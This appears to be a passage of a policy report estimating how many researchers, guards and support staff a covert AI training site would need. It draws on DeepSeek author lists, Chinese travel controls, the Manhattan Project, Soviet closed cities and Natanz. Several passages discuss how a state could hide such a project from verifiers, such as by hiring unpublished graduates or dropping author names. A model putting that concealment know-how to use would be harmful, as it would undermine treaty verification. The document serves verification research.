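| Model | Date | Research and engineering | Data annotation | Business and compliance |
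|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | 105 | 31 | 18 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 148 | 30 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | April 2026 | 270 | Not listed | 48 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | September 2026 | 465 | Not listed | 126 |

The first two rows each leave out two people who worked in more than one group.

Data annotators label examples and write answers for a model to learn from. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (Liu, Mei et al., 2025) still credited a data annotation group in December 2025, but the heading was gone by April 2026. Automation may partly explain this, since DeepSeek now generates many training tasks with software. The company may also have hired an outside vendor or listed the annotators under another heading. At least six people on V4's research and engineering list appear under business and compliance five months later, so the headings are only a rough guide to people's work.

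DeepSeek doesn't list researchers separately from infrastructure engineers, who keep thousands of chips working together. StepFun, another Chinese developer, does. *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) credits 25 people with research and data, 19 with evaluation and 17 with infrastructure. If the same 28 percent of V4's research and engineering list worked on infrastructure, that would be about 75 people. StepFun's list covers only one team's project, though, so it is a weak basis for estimating how a whole company divides its staff.

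Zegart and Johnston count 265 authors on OpenAI's safety report for o1, its reasoning model of late 2024. That is almost as many as the researchers and engineers on V4, but the close match may be a coincidence because each company decides whom to credit.

Author lists probably overstate how many people one model needs. V4.1-Flash has about a third as many weights as the previous generation's V4-Pro, but its research list is 72 percent longer than V4's. Much of the growth may reflect hiring for other projects. The central group is far smaller. Only 31 people contributed to all five papers that Zegart and Johnston examined, and DeepSeek named 18 of the 194 contributors to its R1 model as core contributors.

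A site with more chips doesn't need proportionally more researchers. DeepSeek trained V3 in 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. The reference site could do the same computing in 28 hours.

### Tracing careers from public papers

Zegart and Johnston used public data to assemble rough career histories for most of these people. They looked up the names in OpenAlex, a free catalog of research publications that records the institution each author gave on each paper, and arranged the institutions by date. They found profiles for 211 of the 223 contributors and institutions for 201.

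Of those 201 people, 111 had only been at Chinese institutions. Another 49 had been at an American institution, 31 of them for a single year. Fifty-three contributors had a link to the Chinese Academy of Sciences or one of its institutes. The 49 with American experience had connections to 65 institutions in 26 states, so no single university could have seen the whole pattern. An intelligence service that wanted to know more about them could start with their former supervisors and classmates.

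Some of these careers probably belong to other people with the same name. The current employers in the study include Boston Children's Hospital and the drug company Otsuka, which are unlikely to employ a DeepSeek engineer. Four contributors appear never to have studied or worked in China. Chinese names are especially easy to confuse when written in the Latin alphabet, and three names each appear twice in V4.1-Flash's research list. A verifier who relied on such a catalog alone could spend months investigating the wrong person.

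The catalog also covers beginners poorly. The ten people with profiles but no known institution had published 4.4 papers on average, compared with 61 for the whole group. In June 2026, the Hoover Institution extended the study to seven papers and 356 authors, using a stricter rule for whom to include. The extended study had institutions for 271 of them, or 76 percent, down from 90 percent a year earlier. A secret project could make itself even less visible by hiring graduates who have never published. But they would need experienced people to teach them, and those people usually have a publication record.

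Such records remain useful for a long time. Of the 31 people who contributed to all five early papers, 27 are still on V4.1-Flash's author list, 17 months after the first study appeared. Of the other four, DeepSeek had marked three as departed in V4's list and left out one. The Hoover update again reports 31 people on every paper, so it must have counted differently.

DeepSeek could easily reveal less about who works on its models. Three contributors on the V4.1-Flash list already appear with only an initial for a surname, and companies don't have to publish names at all.

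### Passports and travel permits

China appears to regard some of these people as too valuable to travel freely. In March 2025, the American news site The Information reported that DeepSeek's owner, the hedge fund High-Flyer, was holding the passports of key employees. According to NDTV's *DeepSeek asks staff not to leave China, takes away passports*, this applied especially to research and development staff, who could not leave the country without approval.

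It is unclear who ordered the confiscation of employees' passports. Asia Business Daily's *Confiscation of Employees' Passports, Ban on Overseas Travel* attributes it to the Chinese government in one sentence and to High-Flyer in another. The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns* does not settle who was responsible. It also reports that officials in Zhejiang, High-Flyer's home province, were screening potential investors before they could meet DeepSeek's managers.

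Bloomberg reported in May 2026 that the controls had spread to other private companies. Employers were asking leading researchers to hand in their passports because their work might involve state or commercial secrets, according to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*. Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war* names Alibaba as one of the companies and says founders and executives also needed official approval. Bloomberg's sources did not specify which jobs the rules covered or how widely they applied.

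These accounts rest on anonymous sources in two main reports, published more than a year apart. Some DeepSeek researchers have probably handed in their passports, but the number of people, the legal basis and the government's exact role remain unconfirmed.

Travel controls make it harder for a foreign intelligence service to meet an engineer at a conference. They also make a researcher's absence from conferences a weaker sign of secret work, because if a country's leading AI researchers all stay at home, a missing speaker could just as well work at a lawful company.

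### What changes when engineers disappear

Engineers who joined a secret project would leave gaps in public and professional life.

| Change | Who might notice | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Papers stop | Co-authors, journalists, users of citation databases | The employer publishes less |
| A public code account falls silent | People who use the software | A new job or private code |
| Conference travel ends | Organizers and former colleagues | Travel controls or a refused visa |
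| Messages from recruiters go unanswered | Recruiters and competing companies | A good salary or an order not to reply |
| A name disappears from company reports | Journalists and competitors | Work on a different project |

Journalists already look for such gaps. DeepSeek put an asterisk beside ten names in V4's author list to show that they had left the team. TechNode's *DeepSeek V4 report shows multiple R&D staff departures* (2026) covered this the same month. It cited the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily, which said at least five core staff had left since mid-2025 and identified their fields, including reasoning and base models. But DeepSeek had marked the departures itself, and a company helping to hide a project could leave out the asterisks or keep crediting people who had left.

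Code can reveal a change sooner than papers, which may appear months after the work. DeepSeek's engineers publish some of their low-level software, such as the chip program DeepGEMM, under their own names on the code-sharing site GitHub. Users who report bugs there will notice if the usual maintainer stops answering. But a colleague can take over the work done through that maintainer's account, and many good engineers have never published any code.

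Recruiters follow these people closely because the companies they recruit for want to hire them. If someone declines every offer and then stops replying, a recruiter may wonder where they have gone. A government can interfere with this source of information too. Noqta (2026), summarizing press reports, says that Zhejiang's authorities told headhunters to stop recruiting from DeepSeek. No stronger source confirms this, but such an order would be easy to give.

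Ordinary turnover hides some departures. Of the 260 researchers and engineers whom DeepSeek listed as current in April 2026, seven had been marked with an asterisk as departed by September. At that annual rate of 6 or 7 percent, a research staff of 465 would lose about 30 people a year. The true number may be higher, because several other names on V4's list are missing from the September list without explanation.

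A project that needed 300 engineers could therefore take 30 from each of ten companies this size and only double the usual departures. Most people who leave an AI company join a competitor, a university or a start-up, so investigators would learn more by looking for those who never reappear than by counting resignations. The government could instead move one complete team, whose members already work well together, but the company's own models would then suffer and outsiders would notice.

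### When silence is innocent

Commercial laboratories have good reasons to publish less. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 withheld the model's size, hardware and training method, citing competition and safety. None of the main DeepSeek papers that the Hoover researchers examined came out in the almost 11 months between R1 in January 2025 and V3.2 that December. DeepSeek was openly developing models throughout that time and some of its staff published smaller papers, so it would have been wrong to treat the gap as a sign of secret work.

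Even more researchers would stop publishing under an agreement that banned frontier research. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills and guesses that such work would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level. If 30,000 people did this research before the ban, 27,000 stopped, and another 300 joined a secret project, only about one in 90 of the people who had stopped publishing would be working on that project. Nuclear physicists noticed a similar silence in American journals in 1942, but under a ban, the agreement itself would explain most of the silence.

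A verifier would therefore need to know what former researchers did next. Most could point to a new employer, colleagues and some visible work. Only two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include monitoring where researchers work, and Scher helped write both. He also suggests interviewing researchers who are especially likely to do banned work, possibly with their own government overseeing the interviews to prevent abuse. If that government were cheating, the researcher's employer or its agents would be present at the interview.

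The strongest evidence would be several people with complementary skills disappearing from public view at about the same time. One missing specialist in chip networks might have retired. An innocent explanation would be harder to find if experts in pretraining, data and evaluation who had once worked with that specialist also disappeared within a few months. However, the disappearances would have to be unrelated to any change at their employer, because one new secrecy policy can silence an entire company.

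### Whether AI reduces the number of engineers

A government might hope to replace many of these people with AI. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February. The figure covers work under human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings, and because it sells Claude, it benefits when the model looks capable.

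Kirgis and colleagues found a clearer limit in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave AI agents the research questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further test on one of the papers with an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had much the same outcome. Two papers are a small sample, and developers have released stronger models since.

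The two findings are compatible because an AI system can lead a well-defined task at a company where people have already decided what is worth trying, yet still fail to turn an open question into research that specialists accept. A secret project would then need fewer programmers, but still need people who can judge well which experiments to run and which results to believe.

These people often have the longest public records. Automation may therefore first remove the staff outsiders are least likely to notice. A project that shrank from 300 engineers to 150 would have half as many people who could leak information, but the number of well-known researchers who had to drop out of public view might hardly change.

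If Claude leads a quarter of the work, a company doesn't necessarily need a quarter fewer staff, because people still have to assign tasks and check the results, and the company may use the time it saves to run more experiments. DeepSeek's author list grew by hundreds of names while the company was automating more of its data production. A secret site would also have to run its AI assistants on its own chips or break its air gap by connecting to an outside service.

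Scher expects that by the time an agreement takes effect, AI systems will do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it. Copies of a model are much harder to detect than people. Inspectors can monitor an AI system more closely than they could decently monitor a person, but only at a facility they know about.

### An estimate for the reference site

The reference site would probably need 100 to 300 researchers and engineers. The low end starts with the 148 on DeepSeek-V3 and assumes that AI saves 26 percent of the labor, which leaves about 110. The high end starts with the 270 on V4, assumes no saving and adds 30 people for work that a commercial company could leave to outside suppliers. The range also depends on several other assumptions:

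- The project is trying to develop a new leading model, not to copy an old one.
- It has already collected its basic training text, so it needs no large crawling or annotation staff.
- It has no public chatbot, customers or advertising, and therefore none of the staff who look after them.
- The people on DeepSeek's lists worked on these models full time. This is probably too high for some of them, but uncredited staff may make up part of the difference.

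A government that only wanted to repeat a published method with more chips might manage with about 60 people, the size of StepFun's project team. DeepSeek describes its methods in detail, and its report on V4.1-Flash says that the later training stages used no new algorithms. But even a familiar method can fail in new ways on 100,000 chips, so relying on such a small team would be a considerable risk. A government that wanted several teams to explore different ideas at once might need as many people as the 465 researchers and engineers on DeepSeek's latest list.

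The main estimate is 150 to 380 skilled staff, including the 50 to 80 people who keep the hardware running. They would not all have to live at the site. Researchers could prepare data and test small models in an ordinary office, where they would attract less attention, but the project would then have to hide the office's connection to the site.

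## The Manhattan Project and the Soviet closed cities: isolating a secret workforce

A government can try to keep several hundred specialists quiet by housing them behind a fence and controlling who and what passes through it. The United States did this during the Second World War for the Manhattan Project, its program to build an atomic bomb. The project enriched uranium at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, produced plutonium at Hanford, Washington, and designed the bomb at Los Alamos, New Mexico.

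### Living behind the fence

Los Alamos had the strictest rules. One fence enclosed the town, and a second, nearly three meters high, enclosed the laboratory. The Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security* explains that staff needed both a clearance and a pass, and that the color of their badge determined which areas they could enter. Even finding the place was difficult. The physicist Nicholas Metropolis was directed to room 9 of a building in Santa Fe, but the building had no room with that number.

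Scientists lived at Los Alamos with their families. From December 1943, censors read their personal mail. Residents posted letters unsealed so the censor could read and seal them, and their correspondents were not supposed to know, according to a memoir quoted in the Los Alamos Daily Post's *Mail Censorship … A (Mostly) Serious Business In Los Alamos*. Security staff also checked telegrams and listened to some long-distance calls. Residents had little privacy, but AI Frontiers overstates their isolation in claiming that they had no communication with the outside world. Until the fall of 1944, they could leave the area only in emergencies. After that, they could make short trips, though not to Santa Fe or Albuquerque, and Army security men watched the nearby towns.

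The authorities had to improvise to hide Los Alamos, a town of young couples. Every worker was officially an "engineer", the Nuclear Museum notes, and most mail went to PO Box 1663 in Santa Fe. In Delaney Hall's *PO Box 1663*, the laboratory historian Alan Carr says that births suddenly rose from hardly any to eight a month. The authorities responded by listing the box number as the place of birth on birth certificates, though a clerk might have found eight births a month at a post office box just as odd.

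Oak Ridge was too big to run this way. A river surrounded it on three sides and guards patrolled a fence on the fourth, according to the Tennessee Encyclopedia, but it drew its workers from Knoxville, a city of 110,000 people about 50 kilometers away. It relied more on compartmentalization, which means giving each worker only the information their task requires. *Security and the Manhattan Project*, a history by the US National Counterintelligence Center, describes how the Army split up the blueprints of its plants so that no one could work out their purpose from a single part. Workers at one uranium plant received a plausible but false account of what they were making.

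Vetting was less strict than one might expect at fenced, secret sites. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, accepted some recruits who raised security doubts because he wanted the bomb quickly. In July 1943, he ordered officials to clear J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, whom he considered essential. An investigator had just reported that Oppenheimer might still be connected with the Communist Party. A secret AI project would face the same choice between speed and strict vetting whenever a leading researcher had foreign friends or opinions that worried security officials.

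### Half a million people

AI Frontiers puts the Manhattan Project's peak workforce at nearly 129,000. Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, found a figure of 125,310 in the project's official personnel history. That figure covers contractors' employees, so the higher one may include soldiers. Only a couple of thousand of these people worked for Los Alamos and its related sites.

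The Manhattan Project had hired about 610,000 people by the end of 1946. Wellerstein estimates that about 485,000 of them had joined by August 1945, nearly four times the number employed at the peak. Some people may be counted twice because they left and came back.

Most of this turnover came from construction. Building crews lost an average of 20 percent of their workers a month at Hanford and 17 percent at Oak Ridge. Even the staff who ran the Oak Ridge plants left at a rate of 6.6 percent a month, about the share of its researchers that DeepSeek appears to lose in a year. Everyone who left knew at least where the site was and roughly how many people worked there.

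The project could tolerate workers leaving because they knew so little about its purpose. When Bill Wilcox asked at his job interview what he would be doing at Oak Ridge, he was told only that it was secret, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Spotlight*. A bricklayer who quit after a month could have told a German spy little about uranium, but he could still have described an enormous guarded plant in Tennessee that nobody would explain.

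### Whom the secret was kept from

The Army hid the project from much of its own government. The historian Ray Smith writes that Tennessee's governor did not officially learn until July 1943 that the federal government had taken nearly 60,000 acres of his state, and even then nobody told him why. Most members of Congress voted for the money without knowing what it was for. In 1944, when the next year's budget reached at least $600 million, officials finally briefed seven leaders of the House and Senate.

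The press was harder to manage. In June 1943, the Office of Censorship asked editors and broadcasters not to mention atomic energy or a list of elements that included uranium. Groves had worried that such a request would do more harm than good, since anyone who read it could guess what the government cared about. Complete silence was also risky, because residents near Oak Ridge and Hanford would have found it strange to read nothing about a project that had taken their neighbors' land. The censors therefore allowed nearby newspapers to carry some local news.

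The system leaked anyway. In late 1943, several Tennessee newspapers reported that the head of the state's draft office had said the works at Oak Ridge were secretly making a weapon that might end the war. Censors had the story withdrawn before it spread far. *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”*, from the Federation of American Scientists, takes its count from the project's official history. Most of those cases were careless talk, but some were false alarms, such as a series of sermons in the South about the power of uranium-235, which investigators traced to a pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago.

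Germany and Japan nevertheless learned almost nothing about the project. According to the Department of Energy's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project*, physicists in both countries heard rumors, but no German or Japanese spy got inside. American authorities caught most German agents quickly. The isolation regime succeeded against these two countries, but both had weak spy networks in the United States and were at war with it. The Soviet Union, by contrast, was an American ally with diplomats and trade officials all over the country and sympathizers inside the project.

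### What the Soviet spies could reach

The main technical problem at Los Alamos was implosion, which uses explosives to squeeze a ball of plutonium evenly from all sides to set off a nuclear explosion. Four people who worked there are known to have spied for the Soviet Union.

| Spy | Job | What he could reach |
|---|---|---|
| Klaus Fuchs | Theoretical physicist in the British team | Nearly everything about the implosion bomb |
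| Theodore Hall | Physicist, 18 when he graduated from Harvard in 1944 | The science of implosion and other parts of the design |
| David Greenglass | Army machinist | Molds for the explosive charges |
| Oscar Seborer | Army electrical technician | The circuit that fired the detonators |

Compartmentalization worked reasonably well on the two soldiers, Greenglass and Seborer. Greenglass passed on a crude sketch and twelve pages of notes, according to the Nuclear Museum. *The fourth atomic spy* (Carr and McGehee, 2021) concludes that Seborer had only a limited view of the project.

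Compartmentalization could not work on Fuchs, who knew as much as anyone about the implosion bomb because he had helped to design it. Los Alamos had also relaxed the rules for scientists. Oppenheimer thought they would solve problems faster if they could talk, so he set up a weekly meeting to discuss each other's work. Groves objected, and they compromised by admitting the scientific staff but keeping out technicians, who could have understood the least of what was said.

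The spies Fuchs, Hall and Greenglass did not know about one another, so Soviet scientists could check one man's information against another's. The Department of Energy estimates that espionage brought the Soviet bomb forward by at least 12 to 18 months.

American counterintelligence missed all four during the war. It did catch people passing secrets at laboratories in Berkeley and Chicago, and the project's official history concluded that prompt action had prevented any substantial loss, as FAS's *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* reports. Fuchs confessed in 1950, and historians did not publicly identify Seborer until 2019. A government that runs a secret site may therefore believe its security is working long after someone has revealed the site.

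Better vetting at the start would have stopped only some of the Los Alamos spies. Fuchs had been a Soviet source since 1941, but Hall and Greenglass began spying in late 1944, when they were already at Los Alamos. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025), a paper on personnel security, reports that most known malicious insiders turn against their organization after joining it.

The Soviet Union needed someone like Fuchs because it wanted to copy the bomb. A verifier looking for a secret training site needs only a location and a good reason to think that the machines there are training a model, which someone like Greenglass could provide. A technician who replaces parts at the site can recognize the hardware and estimate how much of it there is, even if nobody has told him what the model is for.

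### Flyorov and the missing papers

Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist, found a clue to the Manhattan Project in scientific journals, without help from spies. In 1940, he and a colleague had announced in an American journal that uranium atoms sometimes split on their own. Early in 1942, while serving in the air force, he visited a university library to see how foreign physicists had responded. None had, and he noticed that the leading American and British researchers had stopped publishing on nuclear fission altogether. He concluded that the work had become secret, and in April he wrote to Stalin to warn him.

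In 1939, refugee physicists in the United States proposed withholding papers on uranium fission, but most of their American colleagues refused. Attitudes changed after war broke out in Europe, and in April 1940 a committee of the National Research Council began persuading scientists to hold back sensitive results. This hid the findings, but anyone who followed the field could see that physicists had stopped publishing them.

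Flyorov could draw this conclusion because he knew that an important result on fission, one of the most exciting subjects in physics since its discovery in late 1938, would normally have drawn many replies. A lack of fission papers alone would have been weaker evidence, since the war had moved many physicists to radar and other military work. Stalin also could not learn from Flyorov's inference where the work was taking place or how far it had got.

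Soviet intelligence already had better information than Flyorov's letter. In September 1941 it had heard, probably from John Cairncross, who worked for a British minister, that Britain was considering a bomb. The letter supported a suspicion the government already had, and how much it influenced Stalin is uncertain.

Under a ban on frontier AI research, a publishing gap like the one Flyorov noticed would be most informative in a subject that remained legal. If specialists in keeping large computer clusters running all stopped publishing while specialists in neighboring subjects carried on, the ban would not explain the difference.

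### The Soviet closed cities

From the late 1940s, the Soviet Union made this kind of isolation permanent by building closed cities around its nuclear weapons plants and laboratories. By the early 1990s, the ten that belonged to the nuclear ministry together had roughly 700,000 residents. One of them, the weapons design center Arzamas-16, had about 80,000. It did not appear on ordinary maps, and its name combined the name of another city some distance away with a postal code.

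Residents of the Soviet closed cities lived behind guarded fences, and visitors needed permits. In the early years at Chelyabinsk-40, which made plutonium in the Urals, most people could not leave even to see relatives. The rules later softened, but anyone with secret knowledge still had little chance of traveling abroad. In return, the cities offered better housing, higher pay and shops with food that was scarce elsewhere.

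These privileges made isolation easier to bear, and some people came to like it. Many residents of the Soviet closed cities wanted to keep their fences after the Soviet Union collapsed. Los Alamos residents were also attached to their fences, though less strongly. They insisted on keeping them until 1957, while many of the fences at Oak Ridge and Hanford came down within a few years of the war, according to CNM's *The History of New Mexico*, a textbook from a college in Albuquerque.

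The closed cities kept Western governments ignorant of important facts for years. Neither the American nor the British secret services had an agent in Moscow during the war. The CIA considered mid-1953 the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb test, which took place in August 1949.

Information then came from people the Soviet Union had released. In 1945, it had taken German nuclear specialists to work on its program. Most of them worked in separate institutes, some on the Black Sea coast, but a few visited a uranium plant in the Urals to help with faulty equipment. Soviet officials kept many of them away from secret work for several years before sending them home in the 1950s, so that their knowledge would be out of date. British and American officers questioned them anyway, because old technical details were still useful and the plants were still in the same places.

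In August 1957, an American U-2 spy plane photographed Tomsk-7, a closed city in Siberia with a large nuclear complex, about eight years after construction began. The flights were dangerous, and in May 1960 a Soviet missile shot down a U-2 over the Urals.

Satellites now take such pictures without that risk, but a secret training site would be a much harder target than Tomsk-7. It needs hundreds of workers instead of tens of thousands, so it doesn't need a city. An eight-year delay in detection was acceptable for a plant that would operate for decades, but the reference site could finish its largest training run in under ten months.

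### Guards, investigators and cooks

A post staffed around the clock must be filled for 168 hours a week, which takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each. If each is absent for about 15 percent of the year for leave, illness or training, it takes five. The number of guards at the reference site depends mostly on how many posts it has. The estimates below compare a site disguised as an ordinary warehouse with an openly guarded one.

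| Post | Ordinary-looking site | Openly guarded site |
|---|---|---|
| Outer gate | 1 | 2 |
| Building entrance and searches | 1 | 2 |
| Deliveries | 1 | 1 |
| Cameras and alarms | 1 | 2 |
| Patrols | 2 | 4 |
| Armed response team | 0 | 4 |
| Shift commander | 0 | 1 |
| Guards on duty | 6 | 16 |
| Guards employed | 30 | 80 |

Los Alamos had proportionally fewer guards. Its military police grew from 203 to a wartime peak of 495, according to the Department of Energy's *Military Police*. An October 1945 news story, reprinted in Linn's Stamp News, put the town's population at 6,000, or about 12 residents for each guard. At that ratio, the reference site's 150 to 380 skilled staff would need only 13 to 32 guards. But a small site also has to watch its gate around the clock, so the number of guard posts is a better guide to how many guards it needs.

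The Manhattan Project is even less helpful for estimating the number of investigators. In 1944, its security division drew 162 officers and enlisted men from the Army's counterintelligence pool, about one for every 770 workers when its workforce peaked. It also recruited many civilians. The same ratio would give the reference site less than one investigator, which is plainly too few.

It is better to estimate the number of security staff from the work they would do. If checking one person's background takes 40 hours and an investigator works 1,700 hours a year, screening everyone at the site within a year would take 5 to 13 investigators. Monitoring messages and travel, at one officer for every 50 employees, would take 4 to 11 more people. Another 5 to 10 could look for spies, follow up suspicious contacts and control the storage devices that enter and leave.

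| Group | People |
|---|---|
| Researchers, engineers and hardware staff | 150–380 |
| Guards | 30–80 |
| Screening, monitoring and counterintelligence | 15–35 |
| Cooks, cleaners, drivers and medical staff | 20–50 |
| All employees | 215–545 |
| Partners and children | 150–380 |
| Everyone on site | 365–925 |

The estimate assumes one support worker for every ten other employees. It also assumes that half of the skilled staff bring a partner and one child. Leaving families at home would reduce the number of people on site, but relatives would still know that someone had gone away and could not say where.

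Protecting the site from spies therefore adds many people who could talk. They know less than the engineers, but some of what they know would interest a verifier. A cook knows how many people eat there and perhaps that they all use computing terms. A driver knows which institute the visitors come from. Guards see crates arrive and learn who may not bring in a phone. The military police at Los Alamos had no clearance, and once the inner fence was finished, they could enter the laboratory only to escort visitors who also lacked clearance. That kept them away from the bomb designs, but they all knew that the laboratory existed.

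Los Alamos also gives a rough idea of how often such a workforce includes a spy. Four known spies among 6,000 residents is one in 1,500. If each employee of the reference site independently had that chance of spying for a foreign state, the chance that at least one did would be

1 − (1 − 1/1,500)^215 = 13 percent for the smallest staff, and 30 percent for the largest.

The real chance could be much higher or lower. The 6,000 residents included children, and there may have been spies whom nobody identified. But the Soviet Union benefited from an unusual number of educated people who believed in communism, and most of its sources inside the project were volunteers. A verifier cannot count on such sympathy, although some AI engineers might object to breaking a treaty meant to prevent a catastrophe.

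Turnover would further increase the number of potential sources. If employees left as often as they did at the Oak Ridge plants, 14 to 36 would leave every month, while at DeepSeek's apparent rate about that many would leave in a year. A government can forbid people to resign, as the Soviet Union effectively did, but then it has to keep unhappy employees near its most sensitive equipment.

### What isolation costs a project

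Some of the people Groves most wanted disliked his rules. He planned to make the scientists at Los Alamos military officers, but dropped the idea when many of those Oppenheimer was trying to recruit objected. The physicist Edward Condon left after a month because he found the security policy depressing and thought he would be more useful elsewhere.

Manual workers had other complaints. At Hanford, 13 percent of the construction workers who resigned blamed poor working conditions and 7 percent blamed poor living conditions. In an interview quoted in the comments on Wellerstein's article, Robert Bubenzer, a supervisor there, remembered heavy drinking, loneliness and nervous breakdowns. Barbed wire separated men from women, including some husbands from their wives.

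People disagree about how much compartmentalization slowed the work. Leo Szilard, one of the physicists who had first proposed secrecy, told Congress after the war that the bomb could have been ready 18 months earlier if scientists had been able to combine what they knew. Groves thought compartmentalization helped by making people concentrate on their own jobs. Neither man was neutral, and the project finished in three years. But James Franck, another physicist, complained of wasted talent and lost time even though he accepted that the Army had to be strict. Secrecy probably did slow the science, though by less than Szilard claimed.

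Restricting what each worker may know could make it much harder to fix problems in an AI training run. The cause may be a faulty chip, a bug in the code or bad data, and specialists in all three have to compare their findings. An engineer who isn't allowed to see the hardware logs could spend days looking for an error in code that works.

Recent proposals for a secure American AI project try to avoid isolating everyone. Sella Nevo, lead author of a RAND report on protecting model weights, told AI Frontiers in 2025 that most work at AI companies does not require direct access to the most advanced model's weights. Only small groups would therefore have to work under the strictest of the report's five security levels. Anne Neuberger, a former chief risk officer at the National Security Agency, said the agency began requiring two people to approve risky tasks after Edward Snowden leaked its files.

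These measures suit a project that has to prevent theft but doesn't have to be secret. A covert site also has to hide its existence, and restricting access to the weights doesn't stop a technician or a cook from revealing its location. It would need to isolate many more of its staff than Nevo suggests. Current travel limits on AI researchers in China are mild compared with that kind of isolation.

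Recruitment would suffer in either case. Dean Ball, a policy researcher interviewed for the same article, expects that top engineers told to live in rural North Dakota would join a start-up instead. Background checks can take months or years, and they usually involve interviewing an applicant's friends and former colleagues, which would alert dozens of people that somebody was hiring for secret work.

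Strict screening might also exclude many of the best candidates. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) warns that a large share of the researchers at leading American laboratories are Chinese nationals, whom Beijing could pressure through relatives or money. A Chinese project would have the reverse problem, since about a quarter of the DeepSeek contributors whose careers the Hoover researchers traced had spent time at an American institution. Rejecting them all would probably deprive the project of some of its most experienced people. Groves faced a similar choice and hired Oppenheimer despite the security concerns, and a government in a hurry may well do the same.

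## Natanz: contractors as a way into a closed facility

A government can vet and isolate its own staff, but outsiders also enter guarded sites to install and repair equipment. Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz had guards, underground halls and no direct internet connection, but malware still reached its control system. The plant uses centrifuges, which spin fast to raise the share of the uranium isotope needed for reactors and bombs.

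### How Natanz became known

On August 14, 2002, an exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, told reporters in Washington that Iran was building secret nuclear sites at Natanz and Arak. Gerami and Goldschmidt (2012) write that the group accused Iran of using front companies to disguise the work. The group cited sources inside the Iranian government, according to Al Bawaba's *Opposition group* (2002), but described Natanz as a fuel production plant and research laboratory.

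American intelligence had probably found the site earlier. *NCRI Did Not Discover Natanz* (2006), a post on Arms Control Wonk by the nonproliferation researcher Jeffrey Lewis, draws on a December 2002 report by the trade journalist Mark Hibbs. Hibbs wrote that American analysts had suspected an enrichment plant at Natanz for about a year, based partly on satellite images and information about Iran's purchases. In about mid-2002, the United States gave the coordinates to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Hibbs relied on unnamed officials, but IAEA director Mohamed ElBaradei confirmed the timing.

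Lewis believes someone leaked the American findings to the opposition group, which then got the details wrong. The Christian Science Monitor's *Revelations from inside Iran* mentions a widespread belief that the evidence came from Israeli intelligence. Neither explanation is proven. In December 2002, Corey Hinderstein of the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group, became the first person to publicly identify Natanz as a centrifuge plant, according to Lewis's *NCRI Still Didn't Discover Natanz* (2007).

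A supplier may have helped too. The Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan ran a network that sold centrifuge technology to several countries, including Iran. Lewis cites the journalist Ron Suskind's claim that American intelligence recruited a member of the network, Urs Tinner, in the 1990s and left him in place to identify its customers. Someone who knew what Iran was buying could help explain satellite photographs of the two enormous holes that Iran dug near Natanz.

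The IAEA asked Iran about the reports in September 2002 and planned a visit for October. ElBaradei and his inspectors did not get there until February 21, 2003, more than six months after the press conference. In that time, the reference site could have finished its 29-day run six times. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003), Iran had already installed over 100 of about 1,000 planned centrifuge casings in a pilot plant and was building another plant for more than 50,000 centrifuges. The Arms Control Association reported that the work was further along than the agency had realized.

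Inspectors had more trouble with a workshop in Tehran owned by a company called Kalaye Electric. Iran admitted making centrifuge parts there but denied using any nuclear material. It initially refused a visit, then opened part of the workshop in March and the rest in May. In early June, it was still considering whether to let the inspectors take samples.

The violations that the agency listed that June were Iran's failures to report uranium it had imported in 1991, the processing of that uranium, and the places where it was processed. The construction of Natanz was not among them. Until February 2003, Iran's arrangements with the agency required it to describe a new plant only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. An AI agreement with a similar rule would let a state build most of a training site in secret without breaking the rule.

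On September 21, 2009, Iran itself told the IAEA about its next enrichment plant, Fordow, in a mountain near the city of Qom. Four days later, a senior American official told reporters that Iran had come forward only because it knew US intelligence had found the site. Common Dreams (2009), in a commentary critical of the American account, argues that US intelligence did not know why Iran had done so. If the official was right, a government may disclose a secret site as soon as it learns that someone else knows about it.

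### The companies that Stuxnet reached first

In 2010, security researchers discovered Stuxnet, malware that had damaged centrifuges at Natanz through the equipment that controlled them. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, which have never acknowledged it. Its makers could not send it to the plant over the internet, so they needed a person or device to carry it inside.

Each copy of Stuxnet kept a record of the computers it had passed through. In February 2011, the security company Symantec used these records to trace about 12,000 infections to five organizations with a presence in Iran, which the attackers had targeted between June 2009 and May 2010. Every infection in the sample started from one of ten machines, according to Dark Reading's *Stuxnet Iran Attack Launched From 10 Machines*.

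Symantec did not name the organizations. Kaspersky's *Stuxnet* (2014), from a Russian security company, identified them from the names of infected computers and networks.

| Company | Attacks | Business |
|---|---|---|
| Foolad Technic | June 2009, April 2010 | Automation, mostly for steel and power companies |
| Behpajooh | June 2009, March and May 2010 | Industrial automation |
| Neda Industrial Group | July 2009 | Automation for power, cement, oil and gas |
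| Control-Gostar Jahed | July 2009 | Control systems for oil, metals and energy |
| Probably Kalaye Electric | May 2010 | Centrifuge development |

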